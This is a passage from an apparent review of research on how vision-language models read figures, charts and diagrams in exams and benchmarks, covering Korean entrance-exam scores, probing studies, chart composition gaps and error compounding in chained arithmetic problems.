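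GPT-4o made a conceptual error on question 5, which shows the spectra of an elliptical galaxy and a Seyfert galaxy, a type with an unusually bright centre. It described the lines in both spectra correctly but matched the spectra to the wrong galaxies. Ga and Chang also point out a gap between calculation and conceptual understanding. In question 20, GPT-4o calculated that one star's peak wavelength was half of another's, then failed to recognise that the second was twice the first. Errors of this kind were rare, accounting for one error in 36, made up of two half-counts, both from GPT-4o.

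The share of perception errors is much lower than the 85% that Croteau and Heffernan found among failed answers to middle-school problems. The Korean questions demand more scientific knowledge, so a model has more left to do after reading the figure correctly. The classification is also fairly rough. Gemini helped draft the categories, and a colleague checked the final scheme, but Ga and Chang report no measure of agreement between coders.

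Ga and Chang conclude that the models had fundamental limits even with ideal input. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers support this only in part. It got questions 8, 17 and 18 wrong from typed text but answered them correctly from images of the whole question. It had one attempt per question in each format, so the difference could be chance. There were only three questions it got wrong in every format, and these used a typhoon chart, a satellite image and a pair of wind graphs. Ga and Chang found a perception error in all three, so misreading figures seems to be its most persistent weakness.

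### What makes a question harder for models than for students

A model may score low on a figure question simply because the question is hard. To account for this, de Chillaz, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges for AI in Multimodal STEM Assessments*, compared models with past students on 201 questions with figures from courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. Each question had an average of 546 student answers. The researchers tried each model with five prompts and took the most common score. GPT-4o did best of the models, scoring 58.5% against the students' 62.7%.

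| Type of question | Questions | GPT-4o | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure needed for the answer | 162 | 56.1% | 63.7% |
| Text sufficient without the figure | 39 | 74.0% | 58.8% |
| Line plot | 45 | 55.6% | 64.5% |
| Diagram | 109 | 56.6% | 61.3% |
| Picture | 33 | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| One or two related concepts | 169 | 61.3% | 62.8% |
| Several interacting concepts | 32 | 50.3% | 62.2% |
| Select every correct option | 46 | 45.7% | 59.9% |
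| Linked multiple-choice subparts | 59 | 65.0% | 57.9% |

GPT-4o scored 8 points below the students on questions that needed the figure and 15 points above them on questions where the text was enough, a large difference that the overall scores don't show. The size of this difference is uncertain because the second group of questions is small and the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4o's two scores (49–63% and 60–86%) just overlap. The direction of the difference fits the image removal tests, and here too, removing the unneeded figures barely affected the models' performance.

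GPT-4o beat the students by 7 points on linked questions, which have several subparts, even though it earned credit only if every subpart was right. However, the subparts were multiple choice, and some did not depend on the others. Students' scores also fell as questions got longer, while GPT-4o's held steady. De Chillaz and colleagues therefore suggest that short questions combining several concepts with a necessary figure are the hardest for models without being harder for students.

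GPT-4o's answers also depended on the prompt. At least one of the five prompts led to a correct answer on 75.5% of the questions, 17 percentage points above the majority score. On 31 questions, none of the five prompts led to a correct answer, although more than 40% of students answered correctly. Several of these questions involved reading directions or physical constraints from a diagram, or choosing the right plot from several, which ChatGPT-4o had also failed to do in the physics test.

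*M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with children. Its test contains 1,747 multiple-choice problems from the Kangaroo competition, an international mathematics contest for schools, 932 of them with figures. For the 2024 problems, it also uses the results of more than 68,000 participants in Catalonia, aged 10 to 18. The participants did better on problems with figures than on text-only problems. Every model that scored above chance did worse on problems with figures, and in the full set of problems this held at every school level. The children's results make it hard to argue that the figure problems were simply more difficult.

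The models ranked lowest among the participants on the problems for the youngest children. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored 86.7% of participants at the lowest level and 99.9% at the second highest. GPT-4o outscored only 36.8% at the lowest level, but 93.6% three levels up. This is partly because papers for younger children contain more figures. Torres-Camps and colleagues found that the problems for younger children mostly test visual understanding. Problems for older pupils often repeat the figure's content in the text and require abstract reasoning, so most models did better on figure problems at the higher levels.

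Torres-Camps and colleagues count any problem with a figure as a figure problem, even if the solver doesn't need the figure, so their comparison probably understates how much harder diagram-dependent questions were for these models, especially at the upper levels. Most of the figure problems are in geometry and logic, but subject alone does not explain the gap, because within both subjects the models did worse when a problem needed a figure.

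### Results from late 2025 and 2026

The Korean exam has new questions every November, which lets researchers test new models before the questions can enter their training data. In *2026대학수학능력시험수학영역에서의대규모언어모델평가*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) digitized all 46 questions from the November 2025 mathematics exam within two hours of their release and gave them to 24 models. Only GPT-5 Codex scored 100, and it did so with typed text and a Korean prompt. Grok 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 scored 95 or more. Models consistently did better with typed text than with images, so the form of the input still mattered a year after the exam that Ga and Chang used.

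In November 2026 the leading models came close to full marks on the whole exam. Gu Yu-gyeom of Soonchunhyang University gave them the Korean, mathematics, English and history papers, along with 17 papers from the science and social studies group, which includes Earth Science I. The ZDNet Korea report *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026) describes a setup like Ga and Chang's most favourable one, with questions typed out and pictures and graphs attached as images. The models had no search tool or calculator.

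| Model | Score out of 450 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 450 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 450 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 449.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 449.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 449.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 449.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 438 |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 | 414.7 |

Gu averaged the scores on the 17 science and social studies papers and doubled the result, so a score of 450 requires a correct answer to every question on all of them. A model that missed only one three-point question on these papers would score 449.6.

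The scores that Ga and Chang reported therefore no longer show how well the best models perform. Their conclusion that fundamental limits remain even with ideal input is also out of date, at least for this exam. The questions differ from year to year, but a change in difficulty could hardly explain a rise from 34 points out of 50 to full marks on every science paper. The EPFL and Kangaroo results cover models from 2024 and 2025. It is unclear whether figures are still harder than text for the newest models, relative to people, and an exam on which they score 100% cannot be used to find out.

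Weaker models still lose marks on these papers. K-EXAONE 2.5, from LG AI Research, scored between 96 and 100 in Korean, mathematics and English and got full marks in history, but scored 70.7 out of 100 on the 17 science and social studies papers. Figures could explain the lower score, but those papers also cover many subjects, and 이 notes that the models differed in their reasoning settings and in whether they accepted images.

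The way a product handles files can matter as much as the model behind it. In a Korea Times test reported in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) uploaded the English reading and mathematics papers as PDF files. Claude Opus 5.5 detected that the formulas were garbled, converted the pages into images and got all 74 questions right. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right and left a chart question and a function-graph question blank because it could not recover the figures from the files. Ga and Chang's scores are now dated, but this test supports their finding that the form of the input can decide the result.

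### Picture questions as a guard against cheating

When ChatGPT could not accept images, putting pictures in an exam was an obvious defence against students who used it at home. Another proposal was to write new questions for every sitting, on the theory that models do well on published sample papers because they have seen them in training. *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?* (Newton, Summers and colleagues, 2025) tested both defences at Swansea University in May and June 2024. The researchers pasted each question into a new chat with GPT-4o without instructions, as a student in a hurry might.

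Rewording exam questions made little difference to GPT-4o's scores. On a 100-question sample paper for the UK Medical Licensing Assessment, it got 93 or 94 right (the article gives both figures). The researchers then rewrote every question three times, changing the patients, the wording and the answer options but testing the same knowledge. GPT-4o scored 93, 91 and 95 on the rewritten papers. It also got 60 out of 62 entirely new questions right.

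On sample questions for Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4o did worse on those with pictures. It answered 16 of 23 picture questions correctly (70%), compared with 91 of the 96 others (95%). But it got nine of ten new picture questions right, including some with clinical images that had never been public.

GPT-4o did fail when the answer options were letters on a picture. Newton and colleagues wrote 14 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair tested the same knowledge, but one had words as options and the other had letters on a picture. One pair describes a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed. The student has to recognise the condition, know that it results from damage to a part of the brainstem called the pons, and choose "pons" from a list or find its letter on a picture of a brain. GPT-4o got 13 of the 14 word versions right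 but only two of the picture versions, about as many as it would get by guessing.

The word versions show that the medical reasoning was not the problem. When Newton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the labelled parts in ten of the pictures, it recognised the organ every time but named only 25 of 66 parts correctly. The physics test had shown a similar weakness in matching letters to places on the page.

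Even so, Newton and colleagues advise against relying on such questions. A whole exam in this format would be hard to write and unlikely to test the subject properly, and using it for only some questions gives limited protection. If a quarter of the questions used lettered pictures, a model that got 93% of the rest right and one in seven of the lettered ones would still score 73%. A cheating student could do better by, for example, getting the word "pons" from GPT-4o and then finding the pons on the picture, perhaps with an atlas.

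Others are more hopeful. Ga and Chang recommend unusual diagrams like the typhoon chart for "AI-resistant" questions. De Chillaz and colleagues propose their short questions that depend on a figure for take-home assignments, but note that these disadvantage students with impaired vision, who rely on full text descriptions. Such a description would also make the question easier for a model.

The results from November 2026 greatly weaken this defence. Korean science questions often refer to lettered points on a figure, so a perfect score on every paper suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon can match letters to locations far better than GPT-4o could. Medical pictures might still be harder for them, but an exam board would need to check this with each new model, and a student needs only one model that works. Newton and colleagues concluded that exams of this kind should take place only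 under secure conditions, and that conclusion now has stronger support than it did in 2024.

Exam supervision also has gaps. In the Korea Times article *CSAT perfect scorers shun spotlight amid AI cheating suspicions*, Jung (2026) reports that the top scorer in South Korea's national tax accountant exam admitted to cheating with AI. The education ministry recorded 111 violations of the rules on electronic devices at the November entrance exam, though that figure does not show how many involved AI. The government plans to check telecommunications records and AI service logs. At least three students believed to have earned perfect scores are avoiding publicity for fear of being accused of cheating.

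## Test diagrams and charts: what a model encodes and what it uses

When a model misreads a graph, its working shows the wrong value but not where the error arose. There are three main explanations. The vision encoder may have left the detail out of the vectors it passes to the language model. The vectors may contain the detail, but the language model may not use it. Or the model may rely on a shortcut in the text, so that the figure has little effect on the answer.

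The right fix depends on why the model fails. A better encoder would help if the current one loses detail, while further training of the language model might be enough if the detail is already in the encoder's vectors. Neither would do much to stop a model from relying on shortcuts in the text as long as these keep producing right answers. Exam figures vary too much to separate the three cases, so researchers mostly use simpler figures in which they can change one arrow or colour at a time.

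### Tests of arrows and shortcuts in 2024 and 2025

Giledereli, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A program drew diagrams of two to nine entities, such as a cow, with random arrows between them. When told to reason step by step, the models averaged 95% accuracy when asked which of four text labels appeared in a diagram, but only 68% when asked which of four pairs of entities an arrow connected.

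The same models did much better at identifying connections in real science diagrams, even though these are more complicated. Giledereli and colleagues attribute this to background knowledge. A model that can find the fish and the krill in a food web can take a text shortcut, getting only the names from the figure and using background knowledge to work out which eats which. Even when a diagram showed no connections, the models supplied them from memory, and when the arrows contradicted familiar facts, they tended to ignore the arrows.

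VisOnlyQA, which Kamoi and colleagues released the same year, asked about visible features such as angles and lengths and required very little reasoning. GPT-4o still did far worse than people, so difficult reasoning could not be the only reason models fail on figures.

*CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 diagrams from Wikipedia to test 15 open models for three shortcuts: recognising a remembered image, recalling facts about the subject, and picking up clues from the wording of the question and its options. Remembered images seemed to matter least. On questions about what a diagram contains, the models averaged 81% with the original and 76% with a plain redrawing of the same content.

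The models' scores depended most on wording. On these questions, some models scored about as well without the diagram, although Chi and colleagues had already screened them to remove any questions that did not need one. The models also scored 4 to 9 percentage points higher, depending on the type of question, when sentences replaced the diagram. Part of that advantage arose because the researchers kept only questions that could be answered from the written version.

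Comparisons like these can reveal a shortcut, but they cannot show whether the model lost a detail or kept it and failed to use it, because both lead to the same wrong answer. Telling the two cases apart requires examining the model's internal vectors.

### What probes find in the vectors

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) examined four small open models, mainly Qwen3-VL 8B, which has about eight billion parameters. Each of their diagrams has five lettered shapes (nodes) and coloured arrows (edges) between them. The table gives Qwen3-VL 8B's scores on six of the eleven kinds of question, before and after further training on similar diagrams.

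| Question | Chance | Original model | Language model trained further | Encoder and language model trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 12.5% | 95.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Colour of the edge between A and B | 12.5% | 80.6% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| Number of edges | 20% | 83.8% | 88.3% | 87.8% |
| Whether an edge joins A and B | 50% | 81.2% | 86.1% | 87.8% |
| Direction of the edge between A and B | 50% | 53.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
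| Whether a path leads from A to B | 50% | 55.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |

The original Qwen3-VL 8B usually identified correctly whether an edge was present, but its accuracy on the edge's direction was close to chance. The other three models scored between 49.5% and 50% on direction.

The direction question may be hard partly because it offers "forward" and "backward" without defining them. But the path question is clear, and the score on it is almost as low. The score for whether an edge exists may be too high, because any answer that contains the correct label counts as right, so "not exist" is marked right when the correct label is "exist".

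A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to see what information they hold. Each layer of Qwen3-VL updates its vectors for the pieces of image and text. Yoshida and colleagues trained probes of the form

ŷ = argmax(Wh + b)

Here h is one of the model's vectors. Training the probe sets the numbers in W and b without changing the model. The formula produces a score for each possible answer, such as "forward" or "backward", and the probe picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe can predict an arrow's direction in new diagrams, the vector must contain information about that direction in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a more complicated form, or spread over several vectors.

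Probes can also take shortcuts. In pilot runs, a probe for the colour of node A scored 100% at some positions by outputting whatever colour was in that part of the image, whether or not the node was A. To prevent this, the researchers added diagrams with no node A, for which the correct output was a separate "not present" label.

Probes recovered the colour and shape of node A from the vectors near it, and the number of edges from vectors all over the image, including the blank background. For the features of a particular edge, their accuracy stayed close to chance throughout the vision encoder, but it rose sharply in the language model at the words in the question that name the nodes. The model seems to collect the relevant detail from the image when it reaches those words. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model has information about direction but fails to turn it into a right answer.

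Flowcharts adapted from an existing test provided a clearer case. In the encoder, the probes beat chance on every feature. In the language model, the signal for direction appeared in the middle layers but did not reach the last one. Qwen3-VL 8B got exactly 50% of the direction questions right, which suggests it gave the same answer every time.

The evidence from the probes is weaker than the paper's title implies. A probe counted as successful if it beat chance at all, and for the image vectors, each layer's score was that of its best position. With 200 diagrams in a set, a probe guessing at random would typically score three or four points above or below 50%, and the best of several hundred positions could easily score higher than that. In an appendix, the researchers say that linear probes capture edge direction, edge existence and paths poorly.

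### Whether the model uses what the probes find

Information can be present in a vector without affecting the answer. A causal intervention tests for an effect by changing the vector and seeing whether the answer changes. At the positions where a probe had succeeded, Yoshida and colleagues replaced each vector with an average over all images and positions, which erases anything specific to one diagram. They compared the effect with that of replacing the same number of randomly chosen vectors.

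To identify the shape of node A, Qwen3-VL 8B clearly relied on the vectors at the probe's positions late in the vision encoder. Replacing them lowered its accuracy by 55.7 points more than replacing vectors at random positions. The same intervention lowered accuracy by 10.4 points halfway through the language model and had no effect just before the end, presumably because the model had already copied what it needed to the text positions.

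For direction, the difference was never more than two points either way. This is uninformative because a model already near chance has almost no accuracy to lose.

The paper groups whether an edge exists with the features that models guess at, but Qwen3-VL 8B got it right 81% of the time, and the intervention lowered its accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Unless the scoring rule produced most of that 81%, the model was using information that the probes had missed.

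The best evidence about direction comes from the further training. Training only the language model on 4,900 diagrams with answers, with the vision encoder unchanged, raised the score on direction from 53.9% to 70.8%. Some of the gain may have come from learning what "forward" meant, but the model could not have reached 71% unless the encoder's vectors already contained information about the arrows. The model had therefore failed on direction partly because it did not use that information.

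For paths, by contrast, training only the language model raised the score by three points, while training the encoder as well raised it by twelve. The original encoder had probably lost some of the detail needed to follow a path, or stored it in a form that the language model could not easily learn to use.

Models may leave detail unused because their training text rarely mentions it. Yoshida and colleagues searched the training data of LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of their four models. Only 161 of 558,128 samples in the first training stage and 646 of 665,298 in the second described the direction of an arrow. A model trained on such data has very few examples from which to learn to describe an arrow's direction.

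### Reading two values and combining them

A model can also fail on a chart that it is able to read. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, wrote 1,077 test questions that ask for the sum of two values in a chart, the difference between them, or which is larger. They put each question to four small open models in three ways:

- Extract: the model sees the chart and the question, and reports the two values without answering.
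- Solve: the model gets the question and the correct values but no chart.
- Direct: the model sees the chart and the question, and gives only the answer.

The researchers call it a composition failure when a model passes Extract and Solve but fails Direct, meaning it can solve each step separately but not the whole problem. The resulting shortfall is called the composition gap. The table shows accuracy on the three tests, then the results of four attempts to close the gap.

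| Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Prompt to find the values first | Two separate calls | Trained on answers | Trained on values, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 59.1% | 75.1% | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 53.4% | 79.7% | 77.3% | 91.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 11.6% | 90.7% | 87.7% | 94.0% |
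| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2% | 98.1% | 61.6% | 53.9% | 82.1% | 72.8% | 86.0% |

InternVL3.5-8B gave 360 wrong answers in the Direct test. For 272 of these (76%), it had read the values correctly and had solved the question when given the correct values. For the other models, the share was between 40% and 66%. Most of the remaining errors were on questions where the model had also failed to read the values.

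The share of errors that are composition failures depends on how well a model can read the figure. On computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, Molmo2-O-7B passed the Extract test 21% of the time, so composition failures made up only 18% of its errors. But when it passed both Extract and Solve, it still failed the Direct test 58% of the time.

The Direct prompt told the models not to explain their reasoning or report intermediate values. In the Solve test the values are in the text, but in the Direct test the model has to read two values and combine them without writing them down. The failures show that these models often cannot do this, but they might succeed if they could write out their working, as they normally would.

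Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 85.4% when given both the chart and the correct values in text, almost the same as with the values alone, so the image itself did not seem to distract it.

### Training a model to write the values first

Wang, Xie and colleagues propose a remedy called State Realization Tuning, which trains models on about 10,000 chart questions to write the two values and then the answer in one reply. The training adjusts a small set of added weights in the language model and leaves the vision encoder unchanged. For comparison, they also train the same models on the same questions to write only the answer.

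Training the model to write the values before its answer beat answer-only training by 6 to 14 points. It also repaired 93% to 98% of the earlier composition failures, compared with 58% to 82% for answer-only training. In two control experiments, the model wrote either a meaningless marker before the answer or the values after it. These controls did little better than answer-only training, so neither a longer reply nor practice at reporting values is enough. The values help when they are already in the text as the model produces its answer.

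After this training, most of the remaining wrong answers followed from wrong values. In each of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's three training runs, about 960 replies listed the right values, and at most ten of those gave a wrong answer. Its readings also improved, from 81% right before training to 89% after, although the vision encoder did not change. Some of that gain may come from learning the test's conventions, such as the order in which to list the values. The rest would come from detail that the encoder had already recorded but the untrained model had not used.

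Writing down the readings doesn't help a model with the steps it leaves unwritten. In a separate test, a trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to combine three values in calculations such as (a + b) − c. It listed all three values correctly 245 times but still got 48 of those answers wrong.

The researchers also tried to get the same effect by prompting instead of training. They told the original models to identify the two values first and use them, but to report only the final answer. All four models scored lower than in the Direct test. The obvious reason is that the training worked by having models write the values down, and the prompt ruled that out.

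Formatting problems lowered the scores further. InternVL3.5-8B broke the required answer format in 849 of 1,077 replies, which explains its score of 11.6%. With more lenient marking, MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored 62.7%, slightly above its Direct result. Wang, Xie and colleagues first asked for the values and the answer together, but problems with format and length made the results hard to interpret. Their experiment therefore rules out only one particular prompt, and a prompt that lets the model show its working might still do as well as training.

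The results with two separate calls suggest that such a prompt could help considerably. The untrained model reads the chart's values in the first call, then solves the question from its own readings in the second, without the chart. This produced more than 80% of the improvement from training for InternVL3.5-8B and MiniCPM-V 4.5, but only about 40% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, partly because that model was the weakest at solving questions even from correct values.

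### When a description of the figure helps

A written description of the whole figure may also help. In the chemistry test described earlier, InternVL3-78B gained 6.5 points when it worked from its own description instead of the figure. In *PhysUniBench*, a test of 3,304 undergraduate physics questions that each have a figure, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did better when they replaced the figures with captions written by GPT-4o. The gain was clearest in mechanics and atomic physics, and smaller in thermodynamics and quantum mechanics.

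Even short captions improved the results, and GPT-4o scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the open-ended questions (31.2% against 42.7%). This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's captions helped by working out part of the solution. Wang, Su and colleagues suggest that vision encoders fail to capture abstract relations such as forces and frames of reference, which captions put into words. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because GPT-4o has its own encoder. Its captions show what was visible in the figure but not what Gemini 2.5 Pro had encoded.

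Gemini 2.5 Pro's multiple-choice scores also look odd. It got 26.9% with four options, barely above chance, while DeepSeek V3, which can't see the figures, got 34.1%. Something other than vision, such as the format of its answers, may have lowered Gemini's scores, and the captions may have helped with that problem too.

A description helps only if it contains the information needed to answer the question. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger open model, with its reasoning mode off. The model answered questions about diagrams from three kinds of input: the image, its own transcription of the image into a list of nodes and connections, and the correct list taken from the file that generated the diagram. It wrote each transcription without seeing the question.

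| Input | Public flowcharts | Public flowcharts, without "connectedTo" questions | Program flowcharts | Logic circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 27–29% | 33–35% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Model's own transcription | 23.5% | 28.4% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correct list from the source file | 87.1% | 84.6% | 99.8% | 94.1% |

The large gap on the public flowcharts is partly an artefact of the test. On 124 of the 720 questions, the expected answer was "connectedTo", a label that appears in the source file but generally not in the image. The model got 123 of these right from the source list and none from the image or its own transcription. The second column excludes these questions, which narrows the gap only a little. The marking also treats "Third-Party" and "Third_Party" as different names, so some correct readings may have been marked wrong.

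Most of the gap remains, and it grows with the size of the diagram. On flowcharts with up to ten nodes, the model scored 55.8% from its first transcriptions and 94.6% from the source list. On flowcharts with 21 to 40 nodes, it scored 0% and 85.2%. Faulty formatting was not the main problem. When the researchers had the model redo the 44 transcriptions that a program could not parse, 42 became usable, but accuracy rose by less than one point.

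A plausible transcription of a diagram can still be wrong. In one insurance flowchart with eight boxes, arrows lead from "Underwriting" to "Loss Prevention" and "Legal Review of Claims". The transcription includes all eight boxes but reverses the arrow to "Legal Review of Claims", so anyone working from it would find only one of the two boxes that follow "Underwriting".

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by altering one connection in the correct list. The model gave the original answer at most 3.5% of the time when the change affected the answer to the question, and at least 92% of the time when it didn't. In both cases it was following the altered list. One wrong arrow in a description can therefore cause a wrong answer to one question without affecting the answer to another.

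The model did well when given the source list, so it could usually reason about these flowcharts. Its poor results came from the step between the image and the text. Difficulty combining reading and reasoning can't be the main cause, because scores stayed low even when transcription separated the two. But the experiment doesn't show whether the encoder lost the connections or the language model failed to use them.

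On the program flowcharts and logic circuits, the transcription did as well as the image because the model read both kinds of diagram almost perfectly. Even a correct description does not always give a better score than an image. On the logic circuits, the source list scored lower than the image, and on a set of Chinese flowcharts, the description and the image scored nearly the same, at 67.7% and 69.8%.

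Descriptions seem to help most when the model can read the necessary detail but has trouble using it directly. Knowing the question in advance may also matter. The models in the chart experiment knew which two values to look for, and InternVL3-78B saw the chemistry question before describing the figure, but Qwen3.5-122B had to transcribe everything. None of these experiments isolated the effect of knowing the question.

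### How far the results apply to newer models

The probing and composition experiments used small open models because probing requires access to a model's internal vectors, which the developers of closed models do not publish, and because small models take little compute to retrain. The exact scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

Difficulty with arrows seems to depend on the model and the diagram. Qwen3-VL 8B could hardly tell which way an arrow pointed, but Qwen3.5-122B worked through the program flowcharts with 99% accuracy when told to write a brief trace of its steps. Many of these flowcharts had 20 to 40 nodes and several levels of branching. This task requires following arrows in the right direction, although the layout may provide clues. The same model scored below 30% on the public flowcharts, so size alone did not solve the problem.

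The composition gap in the chart experiment probably matters less for the newest models, because reasoning models write out the values as they work, without any special training. GPT-5 already showed little sign of such a gap in 2025, since its chemistry and biology scores barely changed when it worked from its own descriptions. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon got full marks on the Korean entrance exam, which required both reading graphs and reasoning from them.

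Lost detail is harder to rule out. A perfect exam score shows only that a model's encoder recorded what those questions needed, at the size and resolution of those images. The encoder could still lose detail in a flowchart of 40 boxes or a small graph in the corner of a scanned page.

Text shortcuts could even become more available as models learn more facts, because a model can use those facts to answer when it can't read a figure. The models from 2024 tended to answer from learned facts even when a diagram's arrows contradicted them. Reversing one arrow in a familiar food web would be an easy way to test whether a current model does the same.

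## Linked arithmetic problems: how errors pass from one step to the next

A model can get a chart question wrong by misreading the chart or by miscalculating, but linked arithmetic problems have no chart to misread. Each is a short word problem whose answer supplies a number for the next, and researchers can make the chain as long as they need. Comparing a model's score on the chain with its scores on the separate problems shows whether linking them makes it less accurate.

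### The independence baseline

If a model gets each step right with probability p, the simplest estimate of its chance of getting all n steps right is p^n.

| Accuracy per step (p) | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right | Length at which the chance drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 35.8% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 81.8% | 69 steps |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that a model that gets each step right with probability p can finish a chain of about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 makes that chain about five times as long, so small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

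The estimate assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors on different steps are independent, and that the model never corrects an error. Differences in difficulty between steps in the same chain have little effect. If accuracy is 99% on four steps and 79% on a fifth, the average is 95% and the chance of getting all five right is 76%, compared with 77% if accuracy is 95% on every step.Gaps in accuracy from one chain to another can change the result much more. If a model gets every step right in half of its chains and 90% of steps right in the other half, its average is again 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step chains without an error instead of 36%.

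The exact chance of an error-free chain is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(all n right) = P(1 right) × P(2 right | 1 right) × … × P(n right | all earlier steps right)

Each factor is conditional on all earlier steps being right. So what a model does after a mistake affects its marks for later steps, but not how often it gets the entire chain right, unless it goes back and corrects the mistake.

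### Pairs of school problems

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) built a test called Compositional GSM from 1,200 problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. They paired the problems and replaced one number in the second problem of each pair with X, the answer to the first. They used a program to calculate the second problem's new answer, and chose pairs where it was a positive whole number close to the original answer.

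In one pair of linked problems, the first asks how many female Scottish unicorns there are if a third of 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands and two thirds of those are female. The answer, X, is 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches, which is a quarter of the volume of Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's. Timothy's locker is therefore 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cubic inches. A model that gets X wrong will also get the volume of Timothy's locker wrong, even if its second calculation is otherwise correct.

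Hosseini and colleagues measure the gap between the score on pairs and the baseline:

Δ = S_comp − S1 × S2

Here S1 is the model's accuracy on the first problems alone, S2 is its accuracy on the second problems with the right number already filled in, and S_comp is the share of pairs in which it gets both right. If a model scores 95% on each, the product of S1 and S2 is about 90%. If it solves only 80% of the pairs, the gap between S_comp and that product is about −10 percentage points. Correlated errors can't explain a gap that large, because even if the model never failed both problems in a pair, it would still solve 90% of the pairs. So the model must do worse on at least one of the problems because they appear together.

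Most of the models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, scored below the baseline. In four model families, the cheaper version did about as well as the expensive one on single problems, or slightly worse, but its gap below the baseline was 2 to 12 times as large. GPT-4o mini was a striking case because it nearly matched GPT-4o on single problems. The direction of these differences is more informative than the exact ratios. With 1,200 pairs and one attempt at each, the margin of error is about two points, and when the smaller gap is close to zero, an error of that size can change the ratio greatly.

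The gap remained even in a model that was good at harder mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, gets more than 80% on a test of high-school competition problems but solved fewer than 60% of these pairs. When Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, its score on single problems kept rising, but its score on pairs rose for the first 100 training steps and had fallen by step 400.

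Memorised answers can't be the main cause of the gap. If they were, models would do better on the original problems than on the altered ones, but most did about equally well on both. Distraction had a clearer effect. Several models got the first problem wrong more often when a second problem followed it, although the second doesn't affect the first. They tended to overlook details, such as a multiplication implied by "each" or "per month".

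Some models also solved the first problem but failed on the second, even though they only had to substitute a number they had just written down and solve an ordinary school problem. Accuracy changed little when an unrelated problem came first, but fell when the second problem needed the first one's answer. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that these models had become too specialised in the format of single GSM8K problems. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related failure, in which models have all the intermediate answers but still get the final one wrong.

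### Forward and backward chains

*Scheherazade* (Miner, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) links up to ten GSM8K problems using conditions instead of numbers. In one forward chain, the clues in the first problem imply that a boy called Jackson is 4 years old. If Jackson is 5, Joseph looks after 12 dogs, and otherwise he looks after 10. Each dog takes half an hour a day, and the task is to find Joseph's weekly hours. Jackson is 4, so Joseph looks after 10 dogs and the answer is 10 × 0.5 × 7 = 35 hours.

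In a backward chain, the condition comes before the facts needed to check it. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs a day if James runs exactly 490 metres a week, and 16 otherwise. The rest of Janet's problem comes next, followed by the facts about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. That makes 540 metres, so the ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet uses seven and sells the other nine at $2 each, earning $18 a day.

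| Model (2024) | Direction | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Forward | 97.1% | 92.0% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | Backward | 97.1% | 97.0% | 72.0% | 35.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forward | 98.6% | 28.0% | 30.2% | 24.0% | 15.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Backward | 98.6% | 87.9% | 59.9% | 17.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Forward | 97.1% | 26.8% | 18.7% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
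| Llama 3.1 70B | Backward | 97.1% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| o1-preview, reasoning | Forward | 100% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| o1-preview, reasoning | Backward | 100% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% | 92.5% |

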